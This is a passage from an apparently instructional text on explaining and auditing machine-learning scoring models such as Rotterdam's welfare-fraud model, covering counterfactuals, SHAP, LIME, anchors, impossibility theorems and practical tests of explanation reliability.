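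A *partial dependence plot* shows the average of these curves over everyone in the data, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains. The Rotterdam journalists' gender test was in effect a partial dependence calculation with two points, male and female. Averaging makes the result easier to read but can hide effects that differ between people. For the two-tree model, with groups of equal size, the plot would show almost no effect of being under 30, while the individual curves would show that age matters a great deal, in different directions for different people.

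Both kinds of curve can include impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has been unemployed for 15 years. *Accumulated local effects* reduce this problem by making only small changes to each file. The analyst divides the input into narrow ranges and looks only at the people already in each one. For claimants who have been unemployed for between 11 and 13 months, the program scores each person at 11 months and again at 13, then averages the differences. In the example this gives 30 points, and every range that doesn't contain the threshold gives 0. Adding up the averages from the lowest range to the highest produces a curve that rises by 30 points around 12 months. Like a partial dependence curve, it shows averages, so it can hide opposite effects.

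### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* starts from the result a person wanted and finds a change in the inputs that would have produced it, whereas the methods above start from a change in the inputs and find the new score. Wachter and colleagues phrase it as a statement that the score would have been different if certain inputs had taken specific other values and everything else had stayed the same.

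To find such a change, a program can look for an altered file *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real file, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the desired score and *d* measures distance. The left-hand term penalises files that miss the desired score, and the right-hand term penalises files that differ a lot from the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to *y*′.

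The result depends on how the analyst measures distance, since months and late forms have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of people's values from the median, and adding up the results. A change then adds less to the total distance if the input varies a lot between people. This method also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

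Suppose a model gives 30 points for 12 or more months of unemployment and 5 points for each late form, and flags anyone with at least 40 points. A claimant with 30 months of unemployment and three late forms scores 45. The model would not flag the claimant if they had been unemployed for less than 12 months or had submitted no more than one form late.

| Change | New score | Distance if the typical deviation is 6 months | Distance if it is 12 months |
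|---|---|---|---|
| From 30 months to 11 | 15 | 19 ÷ 6 = 3.2 | 19 ÷ 12 = 1.6 |
| From three late forms to one | 35 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0 |

In the first population, the nearest counterfactual is that the claimant would not have been flagged with only one late form. This is true but omits unemployment, which supplied 30 of the 45 points. The nearest change is the smallest one on the chosen measure, and it need not involve the main reason for the score. In the second population, the nearest counterfactual involves only unemployment, even though the model and the claimant are the same.

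Wachter and colleagues found equally large differences in practice. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law-school entrance test (LSAT) score and race. They looked for changes to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.

| Measure of distance | Grade average needed | LSAT score needed | Race |
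|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no adjustment for scale | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for scale | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes divided by median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unadjusted measure favoured changes to the grade average because grades are on a much shorter scale than test scores. For another student, it produced a negative grade average. The program also assigned fractional and negative values to race until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data.

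In the final results, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race. This is evidence that the network treated Black students differently because of their race, since a needless change would only have added to the distance. The counterfactuals for white students came from the same network but did not change race, so a counterfactual that leaves a trait unchanged is not evidence that the model ignored that trait.

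Many programs that search for counterfactuals do not guarantee finding the nearest one. Günther and colleagues call the nearest file with a different decision a *strong* counterfactual, and any file with a different decision a *weak* one. A weak counterfactual may include changes that had no effect, such as a new postcode when fewer late forms alone would have changed the decision. An analyst can check for such changes by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the model. Searches that start from different random points can also find different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several.

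### What a verified what-if establishes

Unlike LIME and Shapley values, a counterfactual can be checked directly against the model. If someone enters the changed file into the version of the model that made the decision and the result changes, the counterfactual is true of the model at that point. This check does not require a reference population or a kernel width, and it works however complicated the model is. The search may have used an arbitrary measure of distance, but that affects only which true counterfactual the person receives.

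The statement covers only that file. A claimant who learns that 11 months would give a score of 0 does not yet know where the threshold is, but further tests can find it. If the score is 0 at 0 months and 30 at 13 months, and changes only once in between, testing 6, 9, 11 and 12 months locates the threshold.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose letting people test a limited number of their own what-ifs. They consider a ready-made counterfactual an inefficient way to find errors in a file. In the late-forms example, a claimant whose months of unemployment were recorded incorrectly would receive an explanation that doesn't mention those months.

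*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) also argues for access to what-if tests. It shows that a surprising counterfactual or LIME slope can at most reveal an error somewhere among cases similar to the person's. If two almost identical claimants ought to be treated alike and get different decisions, one decision is wrong, but not necessarily the one being contested. A test with a corrected input, like the one Glenn Rodríguez needed, is more useful because it can show that the contested decision rested on a mistake.

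A what-if test shows how a model's output changes when its inputs are edited, but it does not forecast what would happen if a person's circumstances changed. A claimant who takes a better-paid job, for example, changes their income, employer and time in the post, and the model's output may depend on all three. The test can include these linked changes if the person running it thinks to enter them.

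### Choosing a method

Anyone who can run the model should usually begin with what-if tests and individual curves, because they show its actual outputs. The other methods are useful when there are too many people or inputs to examine one by one, or when only past scores are available.

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Would this result change if this fact were different? | What-if test | The answer covers one file |
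| How does this person's score vary with one input? | Individual curve | Some points may describe impossible people |
| How does the score vary with an input across everyone? | Partial dependence with individual curves, or accumulated local effects if inputs are strongly correlated | An average can hide opposite effects |
| How much does accuracy depend on an input? | Permutation importance | Correlated inputs give different answers with different shuffles |
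| What change would have altered the decision? | Several counterfactuals | The nearest change may not be the main reason |
| Which of many inputs deserve a closer look for this person? | LIME | The width and the ranges affect the answer |
| What simple rule resembles the model's past decisions? | Global surrogate | The model may use different inputs |

For a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, an analyst could use LIME at several widths to shortlist inputs, then change them directly. This would catch inputs that LIME had wrongly included, but not those it had missed.

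## What a single explanation can prove about a model

A claimant who cannot run the model may still receive an explanation, such as a set of Shapley values or a counterfactual. The explanation covers one result, but people often want to use it to predict how the model would treat other files, such as their own after a correction. Whether they can depends largely on what they already know about the model.

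### Ruling out models

Günther and colleagues, in the November 2026 revision of their paper, treat an explanation as a way of narrowing down a list of suspects:

1. The recipient starts with every model they think possible. They may know, for instance, that the office uses a decision tree, but not which one.
2. They discard the models that would not have produced their result.
3. They discard the models that would not have produced their explanation.

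If the third step places no new limit on how the model could score other people, the explanation adds nothing to the result.

Suppose a claimant knows that the office uses one of the late-form models described earlier, which give *w* points for a late form and 20 − *w* for a house move, but does not know *w*. Half the population has a late form, and half has moved house. The claimant has done both and scores 20. Every value of *w* gives that score, so it doesn't help the claimant work out *w*. The office then reports interventional Shapley values of 10 for the late form and 0 for the move. Only *w* = 20 gives those values, so the claimant now knows that someone with a late form and no move would score 20.

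That knowledge is useful only if such people exist. If everyone has either both or neither, as in the office's original records, each real person gets the same score from all these models. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if it can narrow the possible scores of people drawn at random from the population. There must be some chance of drawing a sample for which step 3 rules out a set of scores that was still possible after step 2.

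Ruling out a few models is not enough to learn how the model scores other people. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero for almost everyone. If a claimant learns that the slope is zero at 13 months of unemployment, they can rule out a jump at exactly 13 months, but not one at 12.99. The remaining trees can still give other people any scores that were possible before.

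This is a low standard, because an explanation meets it by ruling out a single unlikely pattern of scores. Günther and colleagues consider it necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

### A slope with and without a bound

A *gradient* explanation gives the slope of the score at the person's values. Suppose a claimant's score is 60 and the slope there is 3 points per month of unemployment. A straight line would put the score at 54 for two fewer months of unemployment, but the model's actual score may differ because the slope may change over that range.

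Suppose the claimant also knows that the curve's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The score *h* months earlier must then lie within

60 − 3*h* ± ½ × 0.5 × *h*²

| Months earlier | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 55 |
| 6 | 33 | 51 |
| 12 | −12 | 60 |

At two months the answer is precise. At 12 months the claimant can no longer be sure that the score was any lower.

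Without the bound, the score two months earlier could be anything, because the curve could turn sharply just before the claimant's position. If the only limit is that the slope stays below 10 points a month in either direction, the earlier score must be between 40 and 80. Knowing that the slope is 3 at the claimant's score of 60 doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change almost immediately to nearly 10 or −10.

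By the general theorem, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness, or any polynomial. They become informative if the recipient knows limits on both the steepness and how fast it changes, or on a polynomial's degree and coefficients. For example, if the model is known to be linear, its score and gradient at one point determine the whole model. But if it may deviate from linear by amounts too small to matter to anyone's score, the gradient is uninformative again.

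### SHAP and the depth of trees

For SHAP, Günther and colleagues analyse the interventional method with exactly calculated shares. They prove that these shares are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, meaning any number of questions in a row.

The shares depend only on the person's own score, the average score, and the scores of files that match the person exactly on at least one input. When inputs vary continuously, a random sample of other people will contain no exact matches. A deep enough tree can draw a tiny box around each person in the sample and give them any score.

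The boxes may change the average score, but changes elsewhere in the tree can offset this. Suppose the boxes contain 1% of the population and raise those people's scores from 20 to 80. The average rises by 0.6 points. Lowering the scores of another 10% of the population, outside the sample, by 6 points each returns the average to its original value. The claimant's Shapley values are the same as before, although the model now scores the sampled people quite differently.

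The same is true of additive models, where the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. SHAP works best here because each input's share is exactly the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can have any number of steps, knowing its height at 13 months is not enough to determine its height at 12.

SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows the tree's maximum depth. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* endpoints, or eight for a depth of 3, and Günther and colleagues' proof uses a sample large enough to occupy all of them. A single tree that gave the same scores as Rotterdam's 500 trees could be up to 4,500 questions deep. The proof would then need roughly 2^4,500 people, a number with 1,355 digits, so the guarantee has no practical value for such a model.

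A shallow tree doesn't make SHAP a reliable guide to which input mattered, either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two yes-or-no inputs. Converted into benefit points, it works like this:

| New account | Moved house | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 40 |
| No | No | 0 |

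If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 25. For a claimant with both facts, learning about the new account first raises the expected score by 5, while learning about it after the move lowers the expected score from 35 to 30. These two effects average to zero, so the explanation attributes none of the claimant's 5 points above the average to the account and all of them to the move. Yet the move makes no difference to the score of anyone with a new account, and only changing the account could change this claimant's score.

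### Anchors and counterfactuals

An *anchor* is a rule that the person's file satisfies, reported with its *precision*, the proportion of people satisfying the rule who get the same result as that person. An office might report that its model flags 95% of people with at least 12 months of unemployment and two late forms. The anchor does not show which people make up the other 5%. They could include people very similar to a claimant who was flagged, so the claimant cannot conclude that the model flags everyone like them.

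If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor is informative only when its precision is 100%, because it then determines the model's output for everyone who satisfies its rule.

Counterfactuals can also be weak or strong. A weak counterfactual shows the model's result for only one file. A strong counterfactual is the nearest file with a different result, which means that every closer file gets the same result as the person's own. In the earlier example of a claimant with 30 months of unemployment and three late forms, the nearest change that altered the result was two fewer late forms, at a distance of 2.0. Moving from 30 months to 20 is a shorter distance, 10 ÷ 6 or about 1.7, so the claimant can conclude that the model would still flag them at 20 months.

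Counterfactuals for models made of trees can be strong in practice, although Günther and colleagues write that no counterfactual in practice is. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, developed a method that finds the nearest counterfactual within seconds, and *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several exact methods, including some for boosted trees, on ten datasets. An agency with such a model could provide strong counterfactuals if it also stated how it measured distance. If the program considers only changes that a person could realistically make, the guarantee covers only those changes.

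The main theorems are as follows.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | Any differentiable function, even with limited steepness; any polynomial | A function with limits on its steepness and on how fast that changes; a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
| Exact interventional SHAP | A tree of any depth; an additive model built from such trees | A tree of limited depth |
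| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | | A tree, of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A tree of limited depth; a function of limited steepness, if the office also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | | A tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

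These theorems concern tabular data with continuous inputs. Benefit files contain many yes-or-no facts, and people often share the same answers, so the proof for SHAP does not directly apply to these files.

### Collecting more explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold when claimants pool any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each one by changing only a tiny part of its behaviour. This also affects analysts who average many people's SHAP values to describe a whole model.

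Anchors are an exception if they overlap. Suppose one rule covers 100 people, 90 of whom the model flags, and a narrower rule inside it covers 20 people, 10 of whom it flags. The 10 people the model doesn't flag under the broader rule are then all covered by the narrower one. The model must therefore flag all of the other 80 people, so the two imperfect anchors together give a perfect anchor for those 80.

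### Attributions no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution can answer a specific question about a model, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison score, and linear if it satisfies the additivity axiom described earlier.

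Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a comparison file to the person's file. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, raw gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of a file.

A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose the reference population is evenly divided between 6, 12 and 18 months of unemployment.

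| Months | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 |
| 18 | 80 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Someone with 12 months of unemployment gets a share of +10 from either model. More unemployment would raise their score under C and lower it under D, so one cannot tell from the share which would happen. Completeness alone is enough to produce this result when a model has one input, but with more inputs the theorem also relies on linearity. It requires a varied enough set of possible models too, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

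"No better than guessing" here means that an analyst's success rates on the rising model and the falling model they judge least accurately add up to no more than 100%. Random guessing always gives a total of 100%. For example, an analyst who ignored the attribution and answered "rises" at random 70% of the time would be right about 70% of the time for a rising model and 30% for a falling one. The theorem proves that an analyst who uses the attribution cannot exceed that total in the worst cases. This does not mean that SHAP is wrong half the time about a typical model.

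*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising the months of unemployment ever lowers the model's score for files like a particular claimant's. The auditor can generate similar files at random, raise the months in each, and compare the scores before and after. If the score fell in at least 1% of such files, the chance of missing all of them in 300 random tests would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

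This calculation holds no matter how complicated the model is. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues prove can require about 20,000 runs, which is still manageable for most models that score benefit claims. However, direct testing can miss rarer exceptions, and whoever does it must be able to run the model.

### Are deployed models arbitrary?

An agency might object that its model is not an arbitrary function, whereas the proofs use models built with tiny boxes around selected people's data, which nobody trains a model to have. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as estimates of how often explanations mislead people. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

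Models trained in the ordinary way can still behave erratically. Günther and colleagues show a random forest whose decision changes back almost as soon as the input moves away from a counterfactual. The regression on Boston house prices predicted negative prices. Bilodeau and colleagues found that attribution methods often did little better than guessing on trained networks too.

Another problem with the objection is that a model may be smooth without the recipient knowing it. A claimant who has not been told cannot use the model's smoothness to draw conclusions. The positive theorems require the recipient to know the limit.

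A better objection is that the framework requires certainty. Someone who knew how boosted trees usually behave might use an explanation to reach a conclusion that is probably right, which would be enough for many purposes. Günther and colleagues leave this to future research. Until someone works out how probable such conclusions are, an agency that wants people to rely on its explanations has to say in what way its model is not arbitrary.

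### What an agency would have to document

| Property | What to publish | What a recipient could then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Limited depth | The type of model, the number of trees and their maximum depth | Some patterns of scores are impossible, though this helps little if there are many trees |
| Limited bending | The fastest rate at which the slope can change, and where this limit applies | The range of scores that a small change could produce |
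| Limited steepness | The largest possible change in score per unit of each input | How far a counterfactual's result extends to similar files |
| Monotonic inputs | Which inputs can only raise the score, and which can only lower it | Whole groups of files that must get the same result |

A limit on how steeply the score can change is easy to use with a counterfactual. Suppose the cut-off is 40, the counterfactual file scores 35, and the score never changes by more than 2 points per month of unemployment. Then any file that differs from the counterfactual only by less than 2.5 months of unemployment must also score below 40.

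Limits on bending and steepness suit models with smooth curves, such as logistic regressions, but cannot apply to boosted trees, whose scores jump. An agency that cannot guarantee a limit on bending everywhere can state a local limit with each explanation, for example that the slope changes by at most 0.5 per month within three months of the claimant's position. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients accompanied by such a local limit are informative for models of limited steepness.

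*Monotonic* inputs, which can only push the score in one direction, may be the most practical option for trees because common training software can enforce the direction. They also make it possible to find perfect anchors without inspecting the model's internals. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) introduces a method for this, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out its steps.

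Suppose a model gives 30 points for 12 or more months of unemployment, 5 for each late form and 5 for a house move, and flags anyone with at least 40. A claimant with 30 months, three late forms and a move scores 50. The program tests whether each fact is needed:

1. It lets the move vary. The score is 45 without it and 50 with it, so the model flags the claimant either way, and the program drops the move from the explanation.
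2. It also lets the number of late forms vary. With no late forms and no move, the score is 30 and the flag disappears, so the program restores the three late forms.
3. It lets the months vary. With no unemployment and no move, the score is 15, so the program restores the 30 months.

Thirty months and three late forms therefore guarantee a flag, whatever else is in the file. More of either can only raise the score, so anyone with at least 30 months and at least three late forms is also flagged. At each step the program computes only the lowest and highest possible scores, so a model with 315 inputs would need about 630 runs. This shortcut works only for inputs that are known to move the score in one direction as they increase. A neighbourhood code has no natural order, so the program would have to try every neighbourhood.

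Recipients cannot check any of these properties from the explanation alone. An auditor with the model file can confirm the depth of its trees. Confirming a limit on bending is harder and usually requires a mathematical proof, because test runs can miss a sharp bend between tested points. The documentation also has to match the version of the model that made the decision. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so it would have needed to check and publish these limits again each time.

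## Testing an explanation before relying on it

When an explanation comes without such guarantees, an auditor who can run the model can still test it. The five checks below can expose an unreliable explanation, but one that passes them all may still be wrong.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run | The main inputs change places, although the model and the file are the same |
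| Change the settings and the reference population | An input's sign or rank depends on a choice that nobody can justify |
| Compare methods | Two methods name different main inputs, and nobody can say why |
| Remove the inputs said to matter | The score moves no more than it does after removing inputs picked at random |
| Try the method on a model with known weights | Inputs that the model ignores get credit |

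### Repeating the run

LIME and many SHAP programs rely on random samples, so two runs on the same file can produce different results. In the earlier example of an income change and a new account, the account gets 36 points if the official learns about the income first and 18 if the official learns about the account first. A program that averaged ten random orders would typically be off from the correct share of 27 by 2 or 3 points. With 1,000 orders, the typical error would be about 0.3 points.

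*Position*, a paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu about explaining AI in finance, reports that LIME's rankings vary significantly when it explains the same input again. To check for this, the analyst has to change the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, because a fixed seed gives the same answer on every run, however unreliable the method is. If the rankings differ between seeds, analysts usually increase the sample size until they settle.

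An exact calculation for trees should never vary. If it does, someone has probably changed the model, the file or the reference population.

An explanation can be stable and still be wrong. If LIME's kernel width is unsuitable, using millions of artificial claimants will only estimate an unhelpful slope more precisely.

### Changing the settings

Some choices, such as LIME's width, have no correct value. Others, such as the reference population, depend on the question and can reverse the sign of an input's share. Take the earlier model that adds 2 points for each month of unemployment, and a claimant with 8 months. If the office compares the claimant with current claimants, who average 10 months, the share for unemployment is −4. If it compares the claimant only with new applicants, who average 3, the share is +10.

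Both calculations are correct. An auditor can list the reasonable settings before seeing any results, run them all, and keep only the conclusions that hold under every setting. Here the auditor could not conclude whether the share is positive or negative, because its sign changes between settings.

### Comparing methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the numbers could not be compared between methods, because LIME reports slopes and SHAP reports shares.

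The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain one claimant's score as follows.

| Input | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New account | +9 | −8 |
| Income change | +6 | +2 |
| Late form | +4 | +5 |
| Age | +1 | −3 |

By absolute value, Method 1's top three inputs are the account, the income change and the late form, while Method 2's are the account, the late form and age.

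| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Proportion of the top three that both methods name | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Proportion that both name in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Proportion that both name with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Proportion that both name in the same position with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.4 |
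| Pairwise rank agreement | Proportion of all pairs of inputs that both put in the same order | 4/6 |

The methods disagree about whether the most important input raised or lowered the score. An auditor who calculated only feature agreement might miss this and think that the methods mostly agreed.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models they had trained: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and four methods based on gradients. One dataset had seven inputs for each of 4,937 defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS had rated each defendant high-risk. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked near the top tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other.

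The methods disagreed more on a German dataset with 20 inputs for each of about 1,000 loan applicants. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regressions. Both results suggest that the methods could disagree severely about a model as large as Rotterdam's.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs for the defendants. Any two sets of five from those seven share at least three inputs, so the lowest possible score was 0.6, and two random sets would score 0.71 on average.

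In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of cases and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the input's value, in 7%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation matches the model. Relying on intuition is particularly risky in an audit, because it favours explanations that the auditor already expects.

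Two methods can disagree without either having failed. For the claimant with 13 months of unemployment, just past the 12-month threshold, a narrow LIME fit gives a slope of 0, while SHAP gives unemployment a large share if most other claimants are below the threshold. LIME measures the effect of small changes, and SHAP compares the claimant with other people. Agreement can also be uninformative when the methods are closely related. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

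The choice of method matters most when the institution and the person challenging its decision have opposing interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a decision usually has many defensible explanations, and that the institution gets to choose among them. With a common type of opaque model, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German loan data. A lender could truthfully give each applicant the one least likely to provoke a complaint. A public body would have less room to do this if it had to publish its method, settings and reference population before making decisions. An agency can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so an auditor should test the model directly and not rely only on the explanations the agency supplies.

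### Removing the inputs said to matter

Suppose a model gives 40 points only for an income change combined with a new account, but the explanation for a claimant with 40 points names a house move as the main reason. Changing the file to show no move leaves the score at 40, while removing the new account reduces it to 0, so the explanation fails the test.

This test can miss an input's influence when another input is enough to produce the same result. If a model flags anyone who was late with a form or has moved house, a claimant who has done both stays flagged unless both facts are removed. An auditor should therefore remove inputs in groups as well as singly, and compare the results with the effect of removing the same number of inputs at random. The replacement values should also be realistic. Programs often substitute the average, but the average of a yes-or-no input, such as whether someone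 has moved house, is usually a fraction that no claimant could have.

A different version of the test removes the top-ranked inputs from everyone's file, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. A faster drop in accuracy suggests a better ranking. Katakam also ran this test on two real datasets, covering the incomes of 45,222 people and 30,000 credit-card customers. The five methods' overall scores differed by only about 2%. Katakam's own method had given the best rankings on the artificial tasks, but it came last on the income data.

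Retraining a model without one of its inputs suits someone who wants to know which inputs carry information, because a correlated input can take the place of the missing one. For an auditor of an existing model, editing files and rerunning that model on them is more relevant.

### Trying the method on known weights

An auditor can write a simple model, such as 20 × late, which ignores house moves, and run the agency's explanation program on it using the agency's own records. The inputs then have the same correlations as in real files, but the auditor knows how the model weights them. If late forms and house moves always coincide and the program splits the credit equally between them, it is using the conditional version of SHAP, whatever the documentation calls it.

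*XAI-Units* (2025) provides ready-made datasets and models for tests of this kind. It gives each model's formula and derives the correct attributions from that formula, relative to a stated comparison case.

If a method fails on such a simple model, that is a strong reason not to use it on a complicated one, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work there, as Katakam's artificial tasks show. When the true rule was a weighted sum, the average rank correlation between LIME's attributions and the true ones was 0.70. It dropped to 0.36 on a task with curved relationships and 0.23 on one in which inputs acted jointly. For SHAP, the figures were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47. An auditor of boosted trees should therefore test the method on a known model that also has thresholds and joint effects.

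### The Bank of England staff simulation

In June 2026, a Bank of England staff blog published a large simulation in which popular explainability methods seemed to fail under ordinary conditions. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise.

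The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They ranked the inputs using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, and compared these rankings with the ranking of the coefficients used to generate the data. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times and reported rank correlations for the top ten inputs.

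With independent inputs, the rankings were almost perfect. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. The rankings often placed inputs from the true top three far down the list and inputs with little or no effect at the top.

These are large errors. If an explanation moved the most important of ten inputs to last place and kept the other nine in the right order, the rank correlation would still be 0.45.

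Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods make it hard to identify what drives a model's behaviour. But they tested the explanations against the rule that produced the data, not against the models they had fitted. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate these two standards in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, much like the earlier distinction between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. They hold that an explanation should describe what the model does, even if the model has learned the wrong thing.

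Suppose the true rule is 20 × late, but late forms and house moves nearly always coincide, so a model learns 10 × late + 10 × moves. An explanation that gives the two inputs equal weight describes this model correctly. In the Bank staff's comparison, it would count as an error because house moves have no weight in the true rule. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore reflect what the models learned rather than faults in the explanations.

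To find out how much, someone would have to compare each explanation with the fitted model, which was not done in the simulation. Linear regression would be the best place to start. With 50,000 rows, it should recover the true coefficients closely unless the noise is very large or some inputs are near-duplicates. For a weighted sum, permutation importance and interventional SHAP depend on each input's coefficient and spread, not on its correlation with other inputs. If their rankings were poor even for the regression, the likely cause would be the software or its settings. If they were poor only for the forests and networks, it would be more likely that those models had learned different weights.

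The blog post also attributes the damage to mild correlation, because the median absolute correlation between two inputs was only about 0.20. But a minority of pairs were more strongly correlated, and these may have caused much of the damage. Repeating the test with only weak correlations would show whether they did.

Wherever the fault lies, the simulation is further evidence against using such rankings to work out what causes overpayments or loan defaults.

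Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated inputs and reporting one figure for each group. In the late-form example, this gives a stable figure. The three models that fit the records divide the credit between late forms and house moves differently, but the two shares always add up to 10, with either version of SHAP. However, a claimant who was late and has not moved can't tell from the combined figure what score to expect.

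### Benchmarks that test against the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculated each input's true importance from the model itself. For tabular data, they trained a neural network on three inputs, each with evenly spaced levels. They defined an input's true importance for a given file as the change in the network's output when that input drops by one level.

Each explanation's score is calculated by taking the smaller of the true and reported share for each input, then adding these up. A perfect explanation scores 1. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and an explanation reports 40%, 40% and 20%, its score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

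Plain gradients averaged 0.98, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. But a gradient is the rate of change for a very small step, so it is almost identical to the yardstick. KernelSHAP compared each file with one in which every input was zero. Its low score therefore shows that it measures something different, which it may still measure well.

Katakam's benchmark, like the Bank staff's simulation, took its ground truth from the rule that generated the data. The networks fitted every training case even though the outcomes contained random noise, which supports the earlier suspicion that they had learned chance patterns.

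Before relying on a ranking of methods, a reader should check how the benchmark defines the right answer. An auditor who wants to know the effect of small changes to the inputs could reasonably choose gradients based on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' results if the model is smooth, but not if it is made of boosted trees.

### Whether explanations help officials catch wrong scores

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the official who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but its predictions were the same for everyone.

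In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged twelve apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. People who saw coefficients were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions.

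The coefficients were the model's actual weights, so the explanation was accurate. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the unusual layouts. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference. People who saw the coefficients also corrected more mistakes in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

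Those participants were not professionals, and the stakes were low. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union, run from October 2019 to June 2020. The counsellors had to judge each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for at least a year. A boosted-tree model gave them a score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could change. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked highest, while 77 counsellors at three other centres did not.

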